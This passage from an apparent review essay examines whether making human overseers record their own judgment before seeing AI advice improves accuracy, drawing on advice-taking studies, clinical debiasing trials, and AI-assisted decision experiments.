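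Another experiment, with 1,232 people, measured accuracy and included bad advice, such as telling participants that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Here the advice-first group did behave as the anchoring account predicts, and extreme advice pulled their estimates away from the true age. Both results can come from the same process, in which people start from the advice and adjust, but not very far. Adjusting tends to make the estimate worse when the advice is about right, and a modest adjustment isn't enough to correct advice that is wildly wrong.

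People who guessed before seeing the advice were more accurate than people who saw it first, whether the advice was good or bad. This is the best laboratory evidence for commit-first, because it suggests a gain on wrong advice with no loss on right advice. In the break-even model, l would then be negative, and commit-first would help however accurate the advisor was. People who saw the advice before guessing were still more accurate than people who had no advice.

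The people who guessed first also used advice imperfectly. When the advice was far from their own guess, they lost confidence in it and tended to ignore it. This protects them from foolish suggestions, but it also leads them to ignore good advice when their own guess is badly wrong. Of the findings here, this one should worry designers of oversight procedures most, since an accurate AI has the most to offer when the disagreement is large.

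### Good information, badly used

These results conflict less than they seem to, because collecting an independent judgment and combining it with advice are separate steps. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's first study, a simple average of the participant's own first estimate and five other people's was off by 55.2 calories, while a simple average of six other people's estimates, in the blindfold condition, was off by 54.9. The participant's own estimate was about as useful as a stranger's, so asking for it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. The error was larger, at 76.2 calories, when participants combined the estimates themselves.

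Making overseers commit first secures an independent judgment, but they still decide how to combine it with the advice. For calorie estimates, a plain average would combine the two better, because some people guess too high and others too low. Diagnoses such as ALS and myasthenia gravis can't be averaged, so taking the choice between them away from the physician would require a statistical rule or a third reviewer.

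Advice is also less independent when the person asking for it reveals their own view. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that thinking independently before asking for advice makes people more likely to do this. Someone who has settled on eight weeks for a project asks "is eight weeks enough?" instead of "how long will this take?" In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), the same researchers found that people who ask in this way gain less from averaging their estimate with their advisor's, because the two share a source of error. A reviewer who types her provisional diagnosis into a chatbot and asks for its opinion makes the same mistake.

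Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt found that people's confidence in their estimates depended mostly on how close the advice came to their own first estimate. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, examine how advice can improve people's best guesses and still make them more overconfident. An overseer who commits first and finds that the AI agrees may therefore stop looking for errors.

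### From calories to AI oversight

Estimating ages and calories is convenient for research because every answer has a measurable error, but few overseers do this kind of task. Push-away, for instance, depends on being able to adjust a number slightly, and a reviewer who has to approve or reject a patch can't change the AI's verdict by 5%. The findings may partly carry over to such choices. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which choosing one of three options at the outset made people worse at using what other group members knew. Still, the estimation studies measure how far people move along a scale, which is different from how often they drop a correct verdict for a wrong one.

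Most participants were students or online workers with little at stake and no special knowledge of the task. Experts have more knowledge of their own that judging first could protect, and perhaps more pride to overcome when they are wrong. Professional experience doesn't remove the tendency to defend a favoured option. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, entrepreneurs read a sequence of information about a business opportunity before accepting or rejecting it. They distorted the information in favour of the option they were leaning towards, which made them more confident and led to more distortion. Experiments on who judges first have found that clinicians often stick to their first answers as well.

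It is also debatable whether discounting advice is a fault. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that people bring to the laboratory a caution that serves them well elsewhere, where trusting too much can have very bad results. A participant who ignores an honest stranger's calorie estimate loses a few pennies. People have more reason to be cautious when an advisor might be careless or want to mislead them, and some AI oversight is meant for that situation.

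Most of this research used human advisors, and people may treat an AI differently. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that researchers should not call it a bias when people follow an AI they have good reason to think accurate, and that people usually make too little use of such advice. Some recent figures suggest that they at least use it more than human advice. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who had made a first forecast gave a company's AI a weight of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79). That is higher than the 0.32 to 0.48 in the meta-analysis, although the method gives more influence to rounds where the forecast and the advice were far apart. When a personal AI also offered advice, the weights were 0.35 for the first forecast, 0.37 for the company's AI and 0.28 for the personal AI.

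These participants all committed to their own judgment first. So did those in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which varied the number of AI advisors, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which tested the effect of an AI sometimes declining to answer. None of these experiments repeats Rader's comparison with an AI as the advisor.

In the third study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 863 people answered questions with or without AI advice, for lower or higher stakes, and could decline to commit to an answer. At lower stakes, AI advice cut the share of responses in which people declined to commit by 30 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 17 points. Higher stakes reduced the loss of accuracy to about 11 points but did not restore people's willingness to admit that they didn't know. Requiring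 overseers to answer before seeing the AI's advice might preserve a record of such admissions, provided the form allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

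## Clinical trials of debiasing without AI

Croskerry's idea that clinicians could learn to catch their own errors led medical researchers to run trials in which doctors or students had to think again before settling on a diagnosis. Most participants worked on written cases, as Qazi's physicians did, but they had no AI to consult and usually no other advisor. Commit-first might work partly by making overseers think properly about the case, and these trials give some idea of the effect of extra thinking alone. The participants also had professional knowledge, unlike most people in psychology studies of calorie estimation.

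### Prompts to think again

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested SLOW, a checklist of questions for clinicians to consider after each case: whether they were sure, whether any data were lacking or didn't link together, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst-case scenario was. The researchers wrote ten cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias, and randomly assigned people to solve them with or without the checklist. Only 76 of the 300 people who signed up gave usable answers, and most of those were doctors. On average, they got 2.8 cases right with the checklist and 3.1 without it (P = 0.49). The checklist group did better on three cases and worse on seven, but none of the differences was significant.

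People who used SLOW liked it anyway, so an organisation that judged a forcing step by asking reviewers whether it helped would have approved it. In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital solved the cases while thinking aloud, most of them with the tool. They rarely changed their minds after answering, though those using SLOW did so slightly more often. Some kept a wrong diagnosis but made a safer plan for the patient, a benefit that the trial's scoring would have missed.

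Guided reflection is more demanding. The clinician writes down a first diagnosis and the findings for and against it, does the same for alternative diagnoses, then ranks them all and gives a final answer. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested 186 students on four cases. Students who gave only a first impression were right on 47% of cases. Final answers were right on 42% of cases among students who had to propose two alternatives, and 41% among those who had to propose six (most managed about three).

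The reflecting students listed the right diagnosis in 70% of cases with the short version and 72% with the long one. This doesn't show better reasoning, because several guesses will include the right diagnosis more often than one guess. But the procedure failed at the final choice in more than a quarter of cases, where students had written down the right diagnosis and then chose a different one.

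Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tried training people in advance. At McMaster University, 145 final-year medical students attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases and how to counter them, while 46 others had the time for private study. The researchers allocated whole teaching groups by date, not at random. In an exam about three weeks later, two cases contained a second diagnosis that students could easily miss after finding the first, such as a dislocated finger joint in a hand that also had a fracture. A second diagnosis was sought by 52% of trained students and 48% of the others. Of those who looked, 54% of trained students and 48% of the others found the right one. In two more cases, the correct diagnosis was uncommon but a common one was tempting, and 45% of each group answered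 correctly.

Sherbino and colleagues also included two cases with no second diagnosis, and 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported one anyway. The students were at least as likely to report a second diagnosis when there was none as when there was one. Simply telling them to keep looking would probably have produced more false findings along with the real ones, and a reviewer told to look harder for faults in an AI's work could have the same problem.

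### Trials with better results

Lambe and colleagues had reason to expect a benefit, because their own review had found guided reflection the most consistently successful approach, with good results in five studies. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes several favourable trials. In one, conscious deliberation made residents (doctors in specialist training) more accurate on complex cases, although it made medical students less accurate. In another, reflection counteracted availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, perhaps because of a recent patient. In a third, by Jenkins, mental health professionals trained to recognise and counter errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children made fewer errors on written cases.

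*Think Twice* reports a small gain from simply revisiting a case. Physicians diagnosed difficult cases and later returned to them. One group was told to look for evidence that supported their diagnosis, another for evidence that contradicted it, and a third for both, while a fourth received no instructions. Overall accuracy rose from 22% to 26% (P < .001), and the four groups did not differ significantly.

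The clearest success against bias came from teaching physicians about diseases. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) recruited 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. The residents spent up to two hours comparing diseases that look alike, either causes of jaundice or causes of chronic diarrhoea, and checked their comparisons against tables that experts had filled in. A week later, in what they thought was a separate study, they read a case labelled as hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease and rated how likely the label was to be right. They then diagnosed six new cases, three of which resembled the labelled case but had other causes.

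On those three cases, residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, against 0.24 for the rest. On the other three, they scored 0.36 against 0.41, which was not a significant difference. The residents who scored 0.24 had done the same exercise in weighing alternatives, but on the other group of diseases. Practice in reflecting therefore wasn't enough to protect them, and they also needed to know which findings distinguished the diseases they were diagnosing.

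*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared asking medical students to list the diagnoses they considered with also giving them a list of possible ones. In the study, 90 students in Berlin ordered tests for six simulated patients with shortness of breath and then diagnosed them. The control group, who gave only a final diagnosis, were right on 49% of cases, and students who also wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered were right on 53%. A third group did the same with a list of 17 possible causes, which included the correct one for only half the cases. They were right 75% of the time when it was on the list and 43% when it wasn't. Their confidence was about 10 points higher than the control group's on a scale from 10 to 100, whether or not the list contained the right answer.

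The table converts the results of the five controlled trials into correct answers per hundred cases. Lambe and Sherbino did not publish confidence intervals for these differences, so their intervals here are approximations from the published averages and percentages. Kämmer's figures adjust for case difficulty, and Mamede's scoring gave half marks for partly correct diagnoses.

| What people did | Compared with | Difference per 100 cases | 95% confidence interval |
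| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLOW checklist | no checklist | −3 | −9 to 5 |
| Guided reflection, two alternatives | first impression | −5 | −14 to 4 |
| Guided reflection, six alternatives | first impression | −6 | −15 to 3 |
| Seminar on biases (uncommon diagnoses) | private study | 1 | −16 to 17 |
| Wrote down and ranked possible diagnoses | final diagnosis only | 4 | −5 to 14 |
| Same, with a list lacking the right answer | final diagnosis only | −3 | −15 to 9 |
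| Same, with a list containing the right answer | final diagnosis only | 23 | 11 to 34 |
| Studied relevant diseases (misleading cases) | studied other diseases | 16 | 5 to 27 |
| Studied relevant diseases (other cases) | studied other diseases | −5 | −17 to 8 |

Both clear gains came from giving people information about the diseases they had to diagnose. The interventions that only asked them to think differently had effects indistinguishable from zero.

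### The average effect in cases per hundred

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues, 2022) pooled 29 studies with 2,732 medical students and professionals. The results varied widely until the researchers removed three studies that had let participants train with the tool beforehand. In the remaining studies, the average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary.

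Converting this into extra correct diagnoses requires a figure for that variation. The standard deviation in Lambe's trial was about 25 percentage points, so a g of 0.20 would mean 5 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, with a confidence interval of about 2.5 to 7. The standard deviation in the SLOW trial works out at about 15 points, which would mean 3 more per hundred. The average tool therefore seems to raise correct diagnoses from 50 per hundred to between 53 and 55. The gain would be nearer 10 per hundred for any study that calculated its effect from the variation in single right-or-wrong answers, which is larger than the variation in people's averages.

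A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as a g of 0.20. None of the five controlled trials had that many people in total, and Sherbino's could reliably detect only differences of at least 20 percentage points. We would therefore expect a run of non-significant results even if the tools gave the average benefit. But small samples don't fully explain the results. Accuracy was slightly lower with SLOW and with both versions of guided reflection, and their confidence intervals largely exclude gains of more than 5 cases per hundred. The pooled average may also be too high if researchers are more likely to publish small trials that succeed.

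Staal and colleagues consider the improvement small but clinically important, and think hospitals could use such tools routinely. AHRQ had earlier concluded that checklists for diagnostic reasoning were not ready for clinical practice. The agency also suggests that the benefits may be smaller outside the laboratory, because experiments tend to use unusually complex cases and junior participants, and they require everyone to use the checklist every time. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* that researchers still study clinicians' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations.

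### Bias or missing knowledge

A reminder to slow down should prevent some diagnostic errors if they come from hasty or biased thinking, but it should do very little if they come from not knowing enough medicine. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*. They had 61 trainees write down interpretations of 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and then check them. One group used a debiasing checklist, with questions such as whether any cognitive bias had affected their judgment. Another used a content checklist of features to examine, such as heart rate and rhythm. A control group was told only to check carefully.

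Half the ECGs contained traps designed to trigger specific biases, and trainees made more errors on them. Neither checklist significantly reduced errors, even on the ECGs with traps, although the debiasing checklist included those same biases. This is evidence against general reminders. It doesn't support content-specific help either, but a list of features may fail because it directs trainees to look at the rhythm without explaining what an abnormal rhythm means.

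Other comparisons are also inconsistent. In a study by Shimizu that AHRQ describes, a list of suggested diagnoses improved medical students' accuracy on difficult cases, but a debiasing checklist did not. Sibbald's earlier trials of the same content checklist did find fewer errors, and one of them used harder ECGs. But *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainee specialists, found no significant benefit from lists of possible diagnoses (P = 0.56) or from extra time (P = 0.74). Staal and colleagues found no subgroup of studies with significantly larger effects. The evidence for content-specific help therefore comes mainly from a few experiments, and in Kämmer's experiment the list helped only when it included the correct diagnosis.

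Mamede's results suggest that bias and missing knowledge work together, with a recent case misleading residents who knew too little to resist it. Residents who hadn't studied the relevant diseases scored 0.24 on cases that resembled the one they had just seen and 0.41 on the others. Residents who had studied those diseases showed no significant drop.

O'Sullivan and Schofield argue that their cases didn't require advanced knowledge, and they saw experienced clinicians make the same mistakes as students. But nearly everyone failed the case that depended on the base rate, which is how common a condition is. Asking "are you sure?" is unlikely to help someone who doesn't know how to calculate with base rates.

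Researchers also disagree about who should benefit most from reflection. Lambe and Sherbino both suggest that students may have gained nothing because beginners already reason slowly and deliberately. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that people may need a certain amount of knowledge before reflection helps. But AHRQ cites evidence that checklists work better for novices than for experts. Sibbald's trial included both novices and experts and found no significant difference in how they responded.

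### When a second look spoils a right answer

Reflection leads people to reconsider right answers as well as wrong ones. In Lambe's two reflection groups, students changed 30 wrong first diagnoses to right ones and 40 right ones to wrong ones. A little under half of their first diagnoses were right, so they corrected roughly one in seven of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned one in five of their right ones.

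The break-even formula for commit-first also works here, with the accuracy of the person's own first answer in place of the AI's. At the rates in Lambe's trial, a second look raises accuracy only if fewer than about 40% of first answers are right. That may be why it helped in *Think Twice*, where only 22% of the physicians' first answers were right, so they had few right answers to lose. At Lambe's rates, the gain there would be about 6 cases per hundred, close to the actual 4. If 80% of first answers were right, the same rates would give a loss of about 14 per hundred. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people should be surer of their right answers when cases are easy.

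According to AHRQ, Shimizu's study similarly found that using a checklist reduced accuracy on easy cases, although Sibbald and colleagues describe the differences as very small and inconsistent. It is often hard to tell in advance which cases are easy, so a hospital can't simply reserve reflection for the difficult ones.

Most second looks don't change the answer. Sibbald's trainees revised 97 of 1,220 interpretations, and the revised ones contained an average of 1.87 errors before and 1.86 after. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015), 47 residents diagnosed 16 cases and then chose which to reconsider. They changed about 8% of their diagnoses, with little overall improvement. One likely explanation is that people who have made a mistake usually don't know it, so they have no particular reason to reopen that case.

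Being systematic from the start may not help either. Sibbald and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Norman in which people who worked through a checklist of ECG features before forming any hypothesis made more errors. Commit-first doesn't require this, since the overseer can form a hypothesis as soon as she likes, but some designers might be tempted to make her complete a long form before she answers.

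### A second look without a second opinion

Unlike these clinicians, an overseer who commits first can compare her answer with the AI's. If the AI is more accurate than she is, she is wrong in most of their disagreements, as in the earlier yes/no example. She can therefore focus her second look on those cases, where most of her answers need changing, whereas Lambe's students had to reconsider everything. So the poor results of unaided reflection don't show that commit-first would fail.

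These trials don't show that committing first would succeed either. They mostly compared one look at a case with two, or untrained people with trained ones. None of them varied whether people saw someone else's answer before or after forming their own. They are most useful for testing the idea that a forcing step works because it makes people think harder. The pooled benefit of 3 to 5 cases per hundred is small compared with the 11.3 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians in Jabbour's study lost to biased AI predictions. If committing first can prevent losses on that scale, it probably has to do so mainly by keeping the AI's answer out of the first judgment rather than by making people think harder.

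The trials also suggest that changing the order in which physicians make a diagnosis and see the AI's suggestion can't make up for missing knowledge. A physician who doesn't know what distinguishes myasthenia gravis from ALS won't find out by typing a diagnosis before the AI's suggestion appears. Mamede's results suggest that she would gain more from studying the conditions that the AI tends to confuse, although that experiment did not involve AI.

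Sibbald's trial came closest to testing a misleading suggestion. Five of the ECGs came with a plausible but wrong diagnosis in the patient's history. In one, a triage nurse was concerned about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that the ECG did not show. On these five, the less experienced trainees averaged 1.84 errors with the plain instruction to check, 1.75 with the debiasing checklist and 1.34 with the content checklist. The more experienced trainees did slightly worse with either checklist than with the plain instruction. But every trainee read the suggested diagnosis along with the ECG, so the trial could not show whether the order mattered. To test that, the researchers would have had to hide the suggested diagnosis from half the trainees until they had written down what they saw.

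## Experiments with lay people advised by AI

Experiments on AI-assisted decisions have made the comparison that Sibbald's trial lacked. Some participants saw the AI's answer along with the case, while others saw the same answer only after recording their own. Most participants were online workers doing short tasks that need no training.

Researchers most often cite the 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested their three forcing designs. It supports forcing in general much better than it supports commit-first.

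### The nutrition experiment

For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then pick a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would get both right about 1% of the time.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. It identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that source and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next most carbohydrate, which contained little. Given a photograph of rice, chicken and broccoli, for example, it might miss the clearly visible rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

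The analysis covered 199 people, who each used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12. Two AI-first designs showed the suggestion immediately and explained it with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of these also gave the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same explanations. In "update", people decided before seeing the suggestion; in "wait", they saw it after a 30-second delay; and in "on demand", they clicked to see it. In a sixth condition, people had no AI.

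The table gives the share of correct answers. The researchers did not publish the AI-right figures, which follow approximately from the other two rows.

| Correct answers | No AI | AI-first designs | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Main carbohydrate source, AI-wrong meals | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Main carbohydrate source, AI-right meals | 40% | 72% | 67% |
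| Both choices, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices, AI-wrong meals | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Both choices, AI-right meals | 17% | 46% | 41% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the main carbohydrate source more than three times as often as people using the AI-first designs. But they were still far less accurate than people with no AI, and forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% for the carbohydrate source and from 30% to 26% for the two choices together, though the second drop was not significant.

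The researchers predicted that forcing would raise accuracy over all the meals, but it made no significant difference. This is probably because it lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the meals the AI got right. For finding the carbohydrate source, that loss means forcing would break even if the AI were right about 79% of the time, barely above the simulated AI's 75%. People in every condition did worse than the AI would have done alone.

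### The result for "update" alone

Buçinca and colleagues published no separate accuracy figures for "update", the only design that made people commit to their own answer first. They reported only that the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

That is weak evidence that the designs worked equally well. About 44 people used each design, and each person saw only three AI errors with that design. Judging by the published standard errors, a difference between two designs on meals the AI got wrong would be significant only if it reached roughly 15 points. The gain for all three together was 19 points, so "update" could have done much better or much worse than the average.

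People using "update" made their first choice under the same conditions as people with no AI, who found the carbohydrate source in 49% of the meals where the AI was wrong. If the final accuracy of people using "update" was close to the combined 27%, either they gave up nearly half of their correct answers after seeing a wrong suggestion, or they put little effort into a first answer that they could change later. In both cases, recording a judgment would have protected it only partially.

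Later papers often leave out this distinction. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive forcing as making a prediction before seeing the AI's output, and cites the 2021 experiment for that definition. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions both withholding information and committing first, and credits them with reducing automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

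### Delay, effort and explanations

The "wait" design could help show whether any benefit comes from commitment or from delay. People using it never recorded a first answer, but the researchers expected them to form their own hypothesis during the delay and then check the AI's explanation against it. If "wait" works as well as "update", writing an answer down may add nothing beyond the time to think of one. The results are compatible with this, but the groups were too small to establish it. A better test would give everyone the same 30 seconds with the photograph and ask only half of them to record an answer.

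People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants at the median. For meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both choices right from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Only the high group's gain was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy thinking hard, and warned that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

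The evidence for such a gap is weaker than this suggests. At finding the carbohydrate source, the high group gained 21 points and the low group gained 17, and both gains were significant. Finding a significant gain in one group but not the other does not establish that the gains differ. The high group liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the AI-first ones, so the people who gained most may also be the most likely to object.

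Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments on this. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

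This doesn't fit well with the idea that effort itself prevents overreliance, since people given the full explanation had less to work out. A better account may be that people check an answer when checking takes little effort. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, in which overreliance depended on the difficulty of the task and of the explanation, and on how much money people could earn. The paper suggests that explanations may have failed in earlier research because they did not make the AI's answer easy enough to verify. A full explanation of a path might let someone check it by adding a few numbers, which is much less work than finding the shortest path from scratch.

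Commit-first takes the opposite approach by making people do the whole task before they check anything. That could still be worthwhile when the AI's explanation is misleading or hard to verify. No group in the partial-explanation experiments answered before seeing the suggestion, so the results can't show which approach catches more errors. In those experiments, people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations, so an uneven benefit may not be unique to forcing.

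### Predicting risk before seeing the score

Buçinca and colleagues justified their "update" design partly by citing an earlier experiment that did report results for commit-first separately. In that experiment, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), online workers read short profiles and estimated risks. 1,156 people estimated the chance that a criminal defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 cases, and some groups had help from a statistical risk assessment.

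The score for each estimate was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who estimates a borrower's risk of default at 30% scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults. The table shows the average scores.

| Who made the estimate | Defendants | Borrowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without the tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
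| People shown the tool's estimate with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who estimated first: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who estimated first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Estimating first produced the best human scores in both settings, but it beat AI-first by only 0.008 for defendants (P = 0.041) and 0.011 for borrowers (P = 0.019), or 3% and 5% of a standard deviation. The advantage is less likely to be a fluke because it appeared in both settings.

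The commit-first group's first estimates were clearly better than those of people who never saw the tool, and almost as good as those of people who could see the tool's estimate. Green and Chen think that seeing the tool's estimates for earlier cases trained people to judge later ones. The AI-first group saw those estimates too, but the commit-first group might have learned more by comparing each one with their own. Part of the benefit of committing first could therefore come from practice, and a test with only one case would miss that part.

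People who estimated first did not become better at recognising when the tool was wrong, and they relied about equally on its good and bad estimates. In both settings, they also tended to rate the tool as more accurate when it had done worse on the cases they saw. Average scores were higher in designs where people matched the tool's estimate more often. The small advantage of estimating first may therefore come from following the tool more closely, since it forecast better than they did.

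Committing first did reduce one kind of unfairness. People who saw the tool's estimate with the case adjusted it upward more for Black defendants than for white ones, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The gap was 0.6 points among people who made their own estimate first.

Two years later, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested directly for anchoring. They gave 531 online workers descriptions of convicted offenders and asked how likely each offender was to be rearrested within three years, and whether the offender had in fact been rearrested. Everyone first practised on 14 cases without the risk assessment tool and learned the outcomes. For the next 25 cases, about half the participants saw the tool's risk estimate with the description, and the rest answered both questions before seeing the estimate and could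 then revise their answers.

Yes/no predictions were 57.4% accurate in the AI-first group and 57.6% accurate in the commit-first group. Rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly either. The commit-first group's final estimates were closer to the tool's than the AI-first group's were, which is the opposite of what anchoring should produce. The AI-first group's estimates were on average 16.1 percentage points away from the tool's, while the commit-first group's started 18.8 points away and ended 13.3 points away.

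This resembles the push-away effect that Rader found with human advice. One possible reason is that asking people again straight after they see the tool's estimate prompts them to revise. The commit-first group reported revising 59% of their risk estimates because of the tool, compared with 36% in the AI-first group.

Moving their risk estimates closer to the tool's did not make people's yes/no predictions more accurate. The tool gave only a percentage, and people often predicted rearrest for offenders whose risk they had put below 50%. They changed 10.2% of their yes/no predictions after seeing the tool's percentage. On a final case, everyone saw the tool's estimate before judging, and the two groups responded similarly, so 25 rounds of committing first had created no obvious habit.

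These two experiments give little reason to expect that committing first makes people more independent of an algorithm, and in Fogliato's experiment it made their risk estimates less so.

### Experiments with language models

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the many studies of AI reliance that appeared from around 2020 typically used models that predict a label. A language model can also give reasons and answer questions, so making a first judgment might protect people more, or the model might more easily talk them out of it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary when a language model helps, but they don't confirm the 2021 result.

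The study closest in design appears in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), which uses it to illustrate a method for testing what people learn from AI fact-checkers. It involved 552 adults. One version of the assistant gave its verdict and explanation first. The other presented evidence and required an initial judgment before revealing the verdict. When people later judged new claims, those who had used the second version showed no detectable advantage (odds ratio 0.79, confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). But the assistant was always right, so participants had no AI errors to catch. The two versions also differed in when people saw the evidence, so even a clear difference in results could not have been attributed to the initial judgment alone.

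*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who had access to a language model early, late, throughout or not at all while writing an essay. When they had enough time, those who worked alone first and got the model late best maintained their essay scores, while early and continuous access tended to lower scores. Under time pressure the order reversed, and late access hardly helped. The same may plausibly apply to reviewers with quotas, though essay scores do not measure how many of the model's mistakes the writers noticed.

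In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with advice from an AI model. Some also received a language model's analysis, either in sequence or all at once. Neither format significantly changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance compared with no analysis. The experiment did not test the effect of committing to an answer before seeing the advice.

*Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study as evidence that forcing steps can sometimes make automation bias worse. The steps in the study, called "read first", "highlight" and "formulate", aimed to protect people from language models' false statements by making them consider their own decision first.

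Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult two-option questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. All participants gave probabilities for each answer before and after talking to the model. Their final accuracy was 71%, so a first judgment followed by free questioning did not bring them up to the model's level. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage, much like forcing in the nutrition experiment.

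Researchers still need to run a simple experiment that randomly assigns people either to commit to their own judgment before seeing the advice of a real language model that is sometimes wrong, or to see the advice first.

### How far online tasks resemble oversight

The kind of AI error may explain why forcing helped in the nutrition experiment while committing first did so little in the risk experiments. In the nutrition experiment, the simulated AI overlooked food that was visible on the plate. A risk tool can reasonably give an offender a 30% chance of rearrest and still be counted as wrong if he is rearrested. Nobody could have found that error by reading his profile more carefully. Experiments on predicting crime or default are therefore weak evidence on whether commit-first helps people find detectable mistakes. Reviewing AI-generated code falls between these cases, because the bug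 is in the file but may take hours to find.

The nutrition experiment probably made errors easier to catch than they are in most oversight. The AI always failed in the same way, and it did so on a quarter of the meals in a session of about 15 minutes. Someone reviewing the output of a good AI product might see no errors for days, and the next error might be of a kind she has never seen.

The stakes were also low. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants $2.50 for the session, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch, and excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried Fogliato's survey failed an attention check, and those who remained spent a median of 10 seconds on each judgment. Hullman's objection that an interruption may help bored participants only by making them pay attention therefore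 applies here. But inattention doesn't fully explain Fogliato's result, because the researchers still found no anchoring after dropping predictions made in under 10 seconds.

People sometimes examine the evidence without being forced to. In trial sessions for their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether claims were true and let them read the source documents for as long as they liked. Participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. To get them to engage with the AI, the researchers asked participants instead whether they would use its prediction or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. The overreliance that forcing is meant to reduce may therefore depend partly on how an experiment, or an employer, sets up the task.

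In most of these experiments, the AI was also better at the task than the people checking it. Unaided participants found the main carbohydrate source in 42% of meals, while the AI found it in 75%. Even with their tool's help, Fogliato's participants were about 8 points less accurate than the tool alone. People who are less accurate than the AI usually gain by deferring to it, and their first judgments contain little that could correct it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that the participants probably did better partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

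## Experiments with clinicians on who judges first

Unlike most online workers, clinicians often know enough to correct a wrong AI answer. But only one of five experiments that compared the two orders with clinicians found that committing first made them more accurate overall.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

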